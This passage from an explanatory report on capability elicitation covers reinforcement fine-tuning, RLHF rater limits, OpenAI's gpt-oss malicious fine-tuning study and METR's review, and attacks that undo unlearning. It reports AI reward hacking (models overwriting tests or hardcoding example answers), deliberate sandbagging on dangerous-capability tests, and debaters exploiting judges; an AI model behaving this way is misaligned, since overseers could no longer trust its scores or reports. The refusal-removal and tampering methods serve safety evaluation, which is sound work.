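In reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, the checker might be a test suite that runs the model's code. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a practice hacking task, the checker compares the model's answer with a secret string hidden on the target computer. Commercial services offer this training too. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, the customer supplies prompts, any reference answers, and a grader that compares text, runs code or gets a score from another model.

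The usual objective is

$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(y\mid x)}\bigl[R(x,y)\bigr] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(y\mid x)\bigr).$$

$R(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p_0(y \mid x)$ and $q(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the model gives that answer before and after training. The first term is the average reward. The second penalizes moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

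Li and Liu derive the best solution, $q^*$, and with it a formula for how the odds between two answers $y_a$ and $y_b$ change:

$$\frac{q^*(y_a \mid x)}{q^*(y_b \mid x)} = \frac{p_0(y_a \mid x)}{p_0(y_b \mid x)} \,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y_a) - R(x,y_b)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose a model flags the faulty step in a protocol 2% of the time and a particular sound step 60% of the time, so the right answer is one-thirtieth as likely as the wrong one. The right answer earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Training then multiplies that ratio by $e^5$, about 148, which makes the right answer about five times as likely as the wrong one without an expert having to explain how to find the error.

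Because the reward depends only on the result, the model can use methods that no demonstrator would show it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the best-known example. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a base model on mathematics, coding and logic problems, rewarding correct answers and a fixed answer format. It skipped supervised fine-tuning on human examples of reasoning because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score.

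The training required the model to generate about 5.3 million answers, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps. Many of the answers were long. DeepSeek initially limited each one to 32,768 tokens and later doubled that limit.

Training can only reinforce an answer that turns up among these attempts. DeepSeek's method compares the 16 answers to a question with one another. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, training strengthens or weakens that answer in proportion to

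$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

When all 16 answers fail, each reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that gets a question right 2% of the time has a 28% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, which is enough over a long run. At one success in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%. DeepSeek's training was limited by what the model happened to try, and hardly by the penalty, because DeepSeek set $\beta$ at 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) states that "the policy can only improve on trajectories it has already sampled."

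A score near zero after reinforcement learning is therefore ambiguous. The model may lack the skill, or it may have it but never have tried the right approach, possibly on purpose. Testers can reduce this ambiguity by starting with demonstrations, mixing in easier problems, or giving credit for partial progress. *VeriGate* (2026) describes one form of partial credit, in which a second model scores individual steps whenever the answer checker gives no useful signal. This made more of the prompts useful for training, but on a set chosen for its difficulty, correctness improved little and stayed close to zero.

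Partial credit from a model also introduces the risk of reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without improving the work it was meant to measure. In the *VeriGate* experiments, when the step scorer supplied the whole reward, its scores rose rapidly but the number of correct answers hardly changed.

Automated checks can also reward bad solutions. *SimHack* (2026) includes two sets of coding problems, each with a deliberate loophole. In one set of 992, the model can overwrite the tests that check its solution. In the other set of 950, the prompt shows some example tests, and the model can earn the reward by writing code that returns just those answers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model from the mathematics experiment, exploited such flaws substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks. The two models share a base but differ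 in more than one part of their later training, so the comparison is strong evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning but does not isolate it.

Reward hacking can make the fine-tuned score too high if the final test has the same loophole as the training tasks. It can also make the score too low if the final test is sound, because the model may have spent its training learning a trick that no longer works. Microsoft advises customers to compare the reward on training data with the reward on separate validation data, and to suspect hacking if the two diverge. This comparison wouldn't catch a loophole in the grader, since the same grader scores both. To catch that, a tester has to read some of the high-scoring answers or check them in a different way.

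### How human preferences both reveal and hide ability

Many answers have no test suite. For these, RLHF usually takes the reward from a model of human preferences, called a reward model. The common way to fit this model assumes that raters prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers. These scores then take the place of $R$ in the objective above.

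Ordinary RLHF both raises and lowers a model's measured ability. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with three more questions. Raters prefer an answer, and training on their preferences makes the model follow instructions, which brings out ability that was hard to reach before. But developers also train on preferences about safety. The preferred reply to a request for help making a pathogen more infectious is a refusal, so the model learns to withhold the answer even if it has a good one.

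*DeepSeek-R1* describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers, which an earlier DeepSeek model compared as a cheap substitute for people. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with replies marked safe or unsafe. A tester who wants to know what a model can do needs one trained for helpfulness but not for safety, which is roughly what a helpful-only model is.

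DeepSeek also limited these rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. It avoided learned reward models altogether for mathematics and code.

### When raters cannot rank the answers

A tester can also use RLHF to train a model on one task, for instance by having biologists compare the model's attempts to fix faulty protocols. Clymer's condition is that the raters can tell an underperforming answer from the best one the model could give in use.

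A model might propose two repairs to the same protocol, both fluent and expert-level. Repair A would work in 80% of laboratories and repair B in 30%, for a reason that only a few specialists know. The raters aren't among them, so half prefer A and half prefer B. A preference probability of 50% means that $r_A = r_B$, so the exponential in the odds formula is $e^0 = 1$. If the model proposed B nine times as often as A before training, it still does afterwards. Hiring more raters or training for longer doesn't change this, because the reward still contains no information about which repair works better.

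A bias that raters share is worse than no information. Suppose 60% of raters prefer B, the worse of two repairs, because it cites more papers. The reward model then scores B higher by $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 58. A model that originally proposed the better repair 90% of the time would then propose the worse one about 86% of the time, even though its measured reward had risen.

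Small real differences are also hard to detect. If 52% of raters prefer the better answer, it takes about 2,500 judgements to put that lead two standard errors from a tie. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) analysed large sets of human preferences and found that most comparisons have small margins and need far more judgements than people usually collect. Lee was studying how to compare finished models, and a reward model can pool evidence across many pairs, so these sample sizes don't carry over directly to training.

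Biologists in general may not be specialised enough to check a model's answers. In a small experiment in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed questions where they had disagreed with a model. They deferred to the model more often on topics near their field than on topics exactly in it. Deferring may be sensible when the model is right, but it makes the experts less useful as an independent check.

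*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model outperformed its human supervisors at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on the test questions, and only 53.8% of the time on the 48 examples they labelled for prompts. With correct labels, the model reached 80%. Neither prompting it with the annotators' labels nor ordinary commercial post-training brought out all of that ability.

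### Better supervision than raters alone

Wen and colleagues also reached 80% with no outside labels. Their method searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another, then uses them in place of human ones. They also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model built this way. On average, this version matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

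The method works only when the tester's idea of a good answer is already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues tried it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, and it did no better than guessing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of such methods, along with methods that train on easy problems in the hope of improving on hard ones. It added distractions such as a character who agrees with one answer, used training sets with few or no malicious examples, and mixed in questions with no factual answer. No technique performed reliably on any of these challenges. A dangerous-capability test will probably face the same difficulties, so labels from the model itself are useful as a second attempt but a poor basis for a ceiling.

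Another approach is to improve the judge. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. In a comparison meant to resemble ordinary RLHF, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Debate clearly helped, but people were still wrong 42% of the time, which makes them poor raters. Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance.

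*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason for such differences. A weaker model judged a stronger model's solutions to coding and logic problems, with or without a critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The main benefit was fewer rewards for wrong answers, which matters because such rewards reinforce flawed reasoning. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and all the problems had answers that a program could check.

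Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 on reward hacking in debate training. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate reduced reward hacking compared with standard AI feedback. For now, a tester can use debate or an independent critic to get better judgments from weak raters, but can't assume that either makes the raters good enough.

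### Removing refusals or training on the task

A developer can often avoid these difficulties by testing a helpful-only model with good prompts. Whether that is enough depends on why the original model might underperform. Redwood Research asks whether a kind of underperformance is concentrated in a few tasks. Aversion to harm is probably spread widely, so a model that underperforms on the dangerous test for this reason would also underperform on other tasks during helpful-only training. If the developer includes some dangerous tasks in that training, the aversion is likely to disappear everywhere. Deliberate underperformance, however, might be confined to the most important tests and never show up during general training.

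| Cause of a low score | General helpful-only training | Training on the dangerous task |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and aversion to harm | Removes most of it | Removes it on that task |
| Copying how people would do the task | May leave it | Human demonstrations reinforce it; a checkable reward can remove it if the model tries something better |
| Unfamiliar tools or answer format | Leaves it, unless the prompt explains them | Removes it, given suitable examples |
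| Deliberate underperformance on a few tests | May miss it | Can remove it, if it also occurs in training and lowers the reward |

The second row is easy to overlook. If a tester asks a helpful-only model to fool a detector that reads its internal activations, the model may write how a person would reply to that request instead of working out what would fool the detector.

Redwood Research describes how a developer could justify stopping at helpful-only training. The developer lists the ways the model might underperform, argues that the training removes most of them, and shows that the rest are unlikely. Evidence against deliberate underperformance could be that the model can't work out how to do it, that its scores fit the trend from earlier models, or that it does well on easy problems and worse on hard ones, as models usually do. Clymer thought that the models of the time weren't capable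 of targeted sandbagging, so prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. That judgement was about those models, and each new model needs fresh evidence.

Stopping there also saves work. Task-specific training is most likely to be worth the extra effort where a good checker exists. In cybersecurity, it is easy to check whether the model captured the flag, and a tester can run thousands of attempts overnight. In biology, the real check is often an experiment that takes weeks, so the tester has to rely on answer keys, demonstrations or raters instead. A disappointing score after training may then reflect weaknesses in those substitutes more than limits in the model.

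## How a fine-tuned capability test is run, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss study

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained it as a determined attacker might and measured what it could then do. This malicious fine-tuning study covered cybersecurity and biology.

OpenAI ran its gpt-oss study to fix a weakness in how developers had assessed earlier open-weight models. Those developers had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, but an attacker can fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

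The study left out AI self-improvement, the third category of risk that OpenAI tracks. Wallace and colleagues thought that gpt-oss was far from the High level in that category and that a little extra training was unlikely to change this. They tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the released version, so scores in the two documents sometimes differ by a few points.

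### Step 1: Choose the attacker and the budget

A fine-tuned score estimates what someone could achieve, so the tester has to decide who that person is. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training data in a dangerous field, and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. They assumed this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

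The last assumption is there because a group that could build its own model would gain little from gpt-oss. The imagined attacker's seven-figure budget could cover a training run like the one for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI says took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or $4.2 million at an assumed price of two dollars an hour. The attacker mostly lacks the expertise, the data and the money for failed runs.

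This attacker is much more capable than the novice in OpenAI's definition of High. The test is still relevant to novices, because a skilled group could tune the model and give it to them. Wallace and colleagues add that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice probably has, so the result is a more cautious estimate of what a novice could achieve alone.

### Step 2: Remove the refusals

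The next step is to train a helpful-only model. Wallace and colleagues ran an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. After they lightly adjusted the training settings, the model refused close to 0% of these prompts and kept its ability on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

OpenAI also separately tested the version trained only to stop refusing. Comparing it with the fully tuned model shows how much of a gain comes from willingness to answer and how much from the later training. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, for example, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused.

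In cybersecurity, this step changed nothing. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in the cyber tests.

### Step 3: Collect tasks from the dangerous field

For biology, Wallace and colleagues collected tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges from the high-school and collegiate levels and an uncategorised set.

The choice of tasks matters because training mostly improves the skills it rewards. In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, so OpenAI added training tasks for that skill. This is the right way to look for a ceiling, because a tester who trains a model only on what it already does well will see little improvement and may wrongly conclude that the model has little room to improve.

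An attacker doesn't have to train on anything that looks dangerous. Wallace and colleagues point out that the skills an attacker wants also have harmless uses, so a model could acquire them as a by-product of training in general science or computer security.

### Step 4: Train the model with tools

A model that will have tools when people use it should also have them during training. Wallace and colleagues trained the biology model to use a web browser, because browsing had substantially raised the biology scores of earlier OpenAI models. The cybersecurity model had a browser, a command-line terminal and standard security software.

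OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with reinforcement learning, using the same training software as for its own reasoning models and the highest reasoning setting in both training and testing. Because gpt-oss had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, the researchers expected targeted improvements in the two fields and no dramatic change in general ability.

People publish solutions to capture-the-flag challenges, so a model with a browser can look up the answer. Training would then reward it for searching, and the final score would measure how well it searches. To prevent this, the researchers blocked websites known to hold solutions and pages that contained the answer or, in most cases, the challenge's name. They saw no cases of cheating.

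### Step 5: Add scaffolds and repeated attempts

An attacker can also use more computing power when running the finished model. One method, consensus, has several copies of the model answer a question independently and takes the most common answer. On a multiple-choice biology test, adding more copies did not raise the score.

In cybersecurity, the researchers tried a method they call internal best-of-k, in which the model proposes several possible next commands at each point in a challenge and then picks one as the best. They also measured pass@k, the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in k attempts.

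Pass@k suits cybersecurity better than biology, where finding out which of twelve attempts is right may take a laboratory experiment.

### Step 6: Test on held-out tasks and compare the scores

The final test has to use tasks that the model did not train on. For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues set aside the professional-level challenges for this test and used a separate public benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. This separation avoids the problem in Ye and colleagues' game experiments, where choosing the version with the best test score favoured versions that had scored well by luck.

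Biology tests are harder to keep separate from training data because so many protocols are online. OpenAI therefore built a new test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. They then introduced mistakes and described how the experiment failed, and the model has to work out what went wrong.

To interpret the scores, OpenAI then compared the tuned model with the company's thresholds for High capability, with human experts where it had their scores, and with other open and closed models.

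### What the training added in biology

The tuned model improved substantially on many of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and giving the model a browser, which are the first things any competent attacker would try.

| Biology test | What it asks for | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers about stages in creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
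| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice answers about know-how that people rarely write down | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | The fault in a published protocol | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts |
| TroubleshootingBench | The fault in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the experts |

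The score in the first row rose from about 0% largely because the model started answering. In the last two rows, the model still scored below the experts even after training aimed at that skill.

The tuned gpt-oss also mostly scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier in 2025. In Wallace and colleagues' tests, it beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other internal biology tests. OpenAI's model card, which reports results for a slightly different version of the tuned model, lists o3 as the best on tacit knowledge too, so the one-point lead is best read as a tie.

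SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further automated tests with OpenAI. On average, the tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio's broader assessment, which included longer design tasks and hands-on attempts to misuse the model, found that the tuned gpt-oss was below o3 in overall reliability and depth. The automated tests probably missed some of that difference.

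OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved some of the remaining biology data. To test whether this had weakened gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that had not had the same reduction, after removing refusals from both. The two models had similar general ability and scored similarly on biology, so halving the data seems to have made little difference. The researchers cautiously infer that an attacker might not gain much by quickly teaching gpt-oss more biology.

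### What the training added in cybersecurity

Training had much less effect on hacking ability. The tuned model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the error bars. According to OpenAI, the tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3.

OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to chain several steps into a whole attack. Without hints, every model scored 0%, including o3. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded with hints, but the model card states that no model solved any scenario even with them.

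A score of zero is informative because the researchers expected a cybersecurity professional to solve all five ranges. But when every model scores zero, the results can't rank the models or show whether fine-tuning brought gpt-oss any closer to success.

Removing refusals and training with a browser helped most in biology but didn't help with the cyber tasks. The original model didn't refuse those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

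The researchers then tried other ways to raise the score. They trained gpt-oss to imitate successful runs from an internal model, a precursor of o3. They also had gpt-oss rewrite those runs in its own words before training on them, which should make them easier to learn from. Neither method helped, and internal best-of-k added only a little. No method added more than four points or would have brought gpt-oss level with o3.

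Repeated attempts raise the score more, but slowly. To estimate how many attempts a given score would take, Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\,\bigl(1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\bigr),$$

where $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If $\alpha = 1$, the attempts are independent. If $\alpha = 0.5$, then 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. With an invented $p$ of 10%, the formula gives 65% after those 100 attempts, compared with almost 100% if they were independent. A low $\alpha$ can also mean that some challenges are much harder than others, so that repetition soon solves the easy ones and keeps failing at the rest.

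According to the fitted curve, reaching 75% on the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. This is a rough estimate. OpenAI describes running each challenge 16 times for the model card, and if the curve was fitted to a similar number of runs, 367 is more than twenty times the number of attempts per challenge in the data.

Whether 367 attempts would deter an attacker depends on the attack. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computers can make that many, but someone breaking into a live system would probably set off an alarm long before the last attempt.

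### Why OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss is weaker than o3, it should also be below High.

For the biology tests, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 as a proxy for what an attacker could get from o3 by disguising harmful requests or splitting them into harmless-looking parts. For the cybersecurity tests, they used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

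The argument is reasonable, but it leaves less room for error than it seems to. In its review of the study, METR says that o3 was close to OpenAI's High threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, the exception being ProtocolQA. A model about as good as o3 is therefore also close to the threshold, so a lot depended on whether the tuned gpt-oss could debug protocols. It matters, then, that gpt-oss still scored below the experts on two separate tests of this skill after training aimed at it.

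The comparison also goes out of date. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology a month before the gpt-oss release, and it has since placed Astra at Critical in cybersecurity. A developer releasing open weights in late 2026 would need a different model to compare against, and it may not have one that is both recent and safely below the threshold.

### The rival open models were not fine-tuned

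OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would let people do more than they already could with open models. It compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, none of which it fine-tuned.

Let $F$ be the tuned score of gpt-oss, $r$ the rival's score without tuning, and $g$ the amount that the same tuning would add to the rival. The study measured a lead of $F - r$. The lead that matters to an attacker choosing between the two models is

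$$F - (r + g).$$

Suppose that gpt-oss scores 60% after tuning, and that the rival scores 55% without tuning but would score 59% with it. The measured lead is 5 points, but if an attacker tuned both models, the lead would be only 1 point.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what the rival models could do in the worst case, but they didn't have the capacity to tune every model. As a partial check, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product that appears to be built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate roughly what browsing adds to an open model.

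For OpenAI's purpose, the error is on the cautious side because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it is. The measured lead was small anyway. On most biology tests, at least one other open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing, though both versions of gpt-oss did significantly better on TroubleshootingBench. But the rivals' scores are too low to serve as ceilings on the rivals' capabilities or to estimate how dangerous the available open models are.

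OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, even after fine-tuning. In the study's original abstract, Wallace and colleagues state that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the 2026 ICLR conference version, they conclude instead that the net new harm from the release is limited. Both statements are based on a comparison with what other models could already do. Whether that comparison is enough to justify a release is a separate question from how the test works.

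### Where the ceiling may be too low

Wallace and colleagues give three reasons why they may have underestimated the model's maximum capability. First, their training sets were small and left out some skills. The cybersecurity data, for example, had many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Second, their scaffolds were basic, and other researchers had got better results from systems that track progress and hand parts of a task to helper agents. Third, reinforcement learning improves reasoning more than it adds knowledge, so further pre-training might restore some of the knowledge OpenAI had filtered out.

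The second reason is the most worrying for the cybersecurity result. Most of the failures the researchers saw had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools, ignored useful hints and gave up too soon on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues use this to explain the small gain, since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in general agent skills. But a better scaffold might fix these problems. Adapting the scaffold more than doubled the small coding model's success on Yu, Bi and colleagues' office tasks. gpt-oss might not have gained as much, but the result makes a four-point gain from a few extra methods look like weak evidence of a ceiling.

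OpenAI says in the model card that the cybersecurity scores are probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially. The study is strong evidence about attackers who train gpt-oss much as OpenAI did, but weaker evidence about attackers with a much better scaffold.

The biology result is more convincing because the researchers found a specific weakness, trained the model to correct it, and checked the result on a new test that was not online. However, most of the tests are harmless substitutes for the steps that would slow down a real attacker, and the researchers admit that the ranking of models changes from one test to another.

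### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the outside expert Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. The reviewers got a draft of the paper, details of the training data and a one-hour question session with its authors. The draft covered an earlier trial on o4-mini, and METR also received transcripts from that trial.

OpenAI wanted only recommendations that would improve the elicitation or the tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, although it did remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

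METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It counts five of the six as implemented:

- Check that the ProtocolQA results were robust. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models.
- Train on biology tasks more like those in ProtocolQA.
- Show how scores change with more computing power at the time of use.
- State what resources the imagined attacker has.
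- Separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability.

The first two probably did the most to make the ceiling accurate. An inflated ProtocolQA score would have made the model look more dangerous than it was, and training data that didn't resemble the test would have made it look less dangerous.

METR considers the sixth urgent recommendation only partly addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert baselines the model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore can't check what score would have led OpenAI to classify the model as High, although they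 can check whether the tuned gpt-oss scored below the experts on ProtocolQA.

METR reports that OpenAI claims to have adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. Across all reviewers, OpenAI says it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. One of the three urgent recommendations it declined was to use best-of-N scaffolding, which generates several answers and selects the best, in all the tests. OpenAI had tried this in some places and expected little gain from doing it everywhere. That may be right, but doing it everywhere would have made the ceiling more secure.

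METR also mentions a case that OpenAI's definition of the attacker did not cover. A biology start-up with more resources than that attacker might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own legitimate work and then publish the new weights. An attacker could start from that model and skip the expensive retraining.

### Whether later open-weight releases repeated the test

Thinking Machines, the company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first open model, Inkling, in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a fine-tuning study meant to bring out worst-case capabilities and credits OpenAI for the framework. Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests. It ran these models, which the *Inkling Model Card* (2026) calls "refusal-suppressed variants", through its tests on weapons and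 cybersecurity. It found that they provided no new help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open models.

That covers removing the refusals and testing the result. The company describes no training on dangerous biology or hacking tasks and publishes no scores for the tuned versions. In capability-testing terms, it tested a helpful-only model but did not measure a full fine-tuned ceiling.

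If Inkling behaves like gpt-oss, the missing training may not matter much. Removing refusals and adding a browser produced most of the biology gain for gpt-oss, and training on hacking challenges added little. But Inkling has 975 billion parameters, compared with 117 billion for gpt-oss-120b, and nobody has published evidence that the same pattern holds for Inkling. Thinking Machines offers Inkling through Tinker, its fine-tuning service, so customers can easily do the kind of training that the published test left out.

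Meta took another approach with Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters that it released in August 2026. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, lists scores on six chemistry and biology benchmarks. Meta found that Glimmer was roughly level with open models of its size and below a much larger one, Kimi K3, on all six. Meta inferred that Glimmer's cybersecurity risk was moderate or lower, without measuring it separately, because Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received that rating.

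The card mentions no adversarial fine-tuning. Meta's inference resembles OpenAI's argument from o3, but that argument was useful because OpenAI had tuned its model for harm before comparing it with a stronger one. Meta's comparison shows only that Glimmer is weaker as released, and an attacker could tune it. Glimmer may well be too small for this to matter, but a fine-tuning test would have provided direct evidence.

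In October 2026 Meta released a far larger open model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as the strongest open model from the United States. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026), Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because users can modify open weights, and that the model had met the release criteria in Meta's own framework. Extra safety training may make refusals harder to remove, but it doesn't measure what the model can do once someone has removed them.

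## Whether the fine-tuned score bounds prompting in practice

The gpt-oss study measured what a model could do after fine-tuning, but it couldn't rule out that some prompt would have done better. To check that, researchers would need to fine-tune a model, attack the same model with the best prompts they can find, and compare the scores. They would need to repeat this on many models, since fine-tuning could score higher on one model by luck.

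Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on 65 models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. A tampering attack, as they define it, tries to bring out a capability by changing a model's weights or internal activations, so fine-tuning is one kind. Borrowing from safety engineering, they propose that evaluators put a model under more stress than its users can, just as engineers design a building to carry several times its expected load.

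### Sixty-five models with knowledge removed

Che and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and used eight unlearning methods to try to make it forget biology that is useful for both medicine and weapons. Some methods train the model to do badly on hazardous texts, some disrupt its internal activations when it reads them, and one trains it to withstand simulated fine-tuning attacks. They saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one version that another group had published.

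These models suit the experiment, even though they don't underperform deliberately, because the original model scored 70% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of this knowledge, and most of the unlearned ones scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore know roughly how much knowledge a successful attack could recover.

Five attacks changed only the input. Two used gradients to choose words, one searched for text to which the model assigned high probability, one had another language model write and revise the prompt, and one was a short text that a person wrote. Each attack had to use a single text for all the questions, because a text made for one question could just push the model towards the right letter, raising the score without revealing any knowledge.

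The other six attacks tampered with the model. Two added trained perturbations to its activations, one of them to the vectors for the input words, much like a soft prompt. A third deleted the least important weights. The last three fine-tuned the model, two on biology papers and one on unrelated encyclopedia text.

For each unlearning method, the table gives scores for the version that best combined forgetting with general usefulness.

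| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Random misdirection with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
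| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Prompting recovered very little of the original model's knowledge from most of these models, while tampering usually recovered most of it. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five input attacks. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues) reports a similar pattern on open-ended coding problems, where only fine-tuning and training against refusals recovered an ability that rerouting had suppressed.

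Fine-tuning was also fast. Che and colleagues say it could undo the best unlearning methods within 16 training steps, though their appendix lists a few runs of 25 and 50 steps. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points on six of the eight methods. That step used biology papers without hazardous content, which are unlikely to have taught the model the answers, so almost certainly the knowledge was still in the weights and the training made it usable again.

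The method built to resist tampering worked, and the table shows a gain of only 8 points. But it also badly damaged the model, whose score on a test of ordinary written answers fell from 78% to 12%. Gradient difference did similar damage. A developer could not release either model as a useful product.

The fine-tuning attacks also used far less compute. By the researchers' count, they took between 1 and 16 forward passes (runs of the model on some text), each with a backward pass to compute the gradient. The two gradient-guided prompt searches took between 2,560 and 25,600 forward passes. The passes weren't all the same size, so the ratio is only approximate, but it fits the earlier argument that training gets far more out of each example than a search over words does.

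### Predicting a prompted score and bounding it

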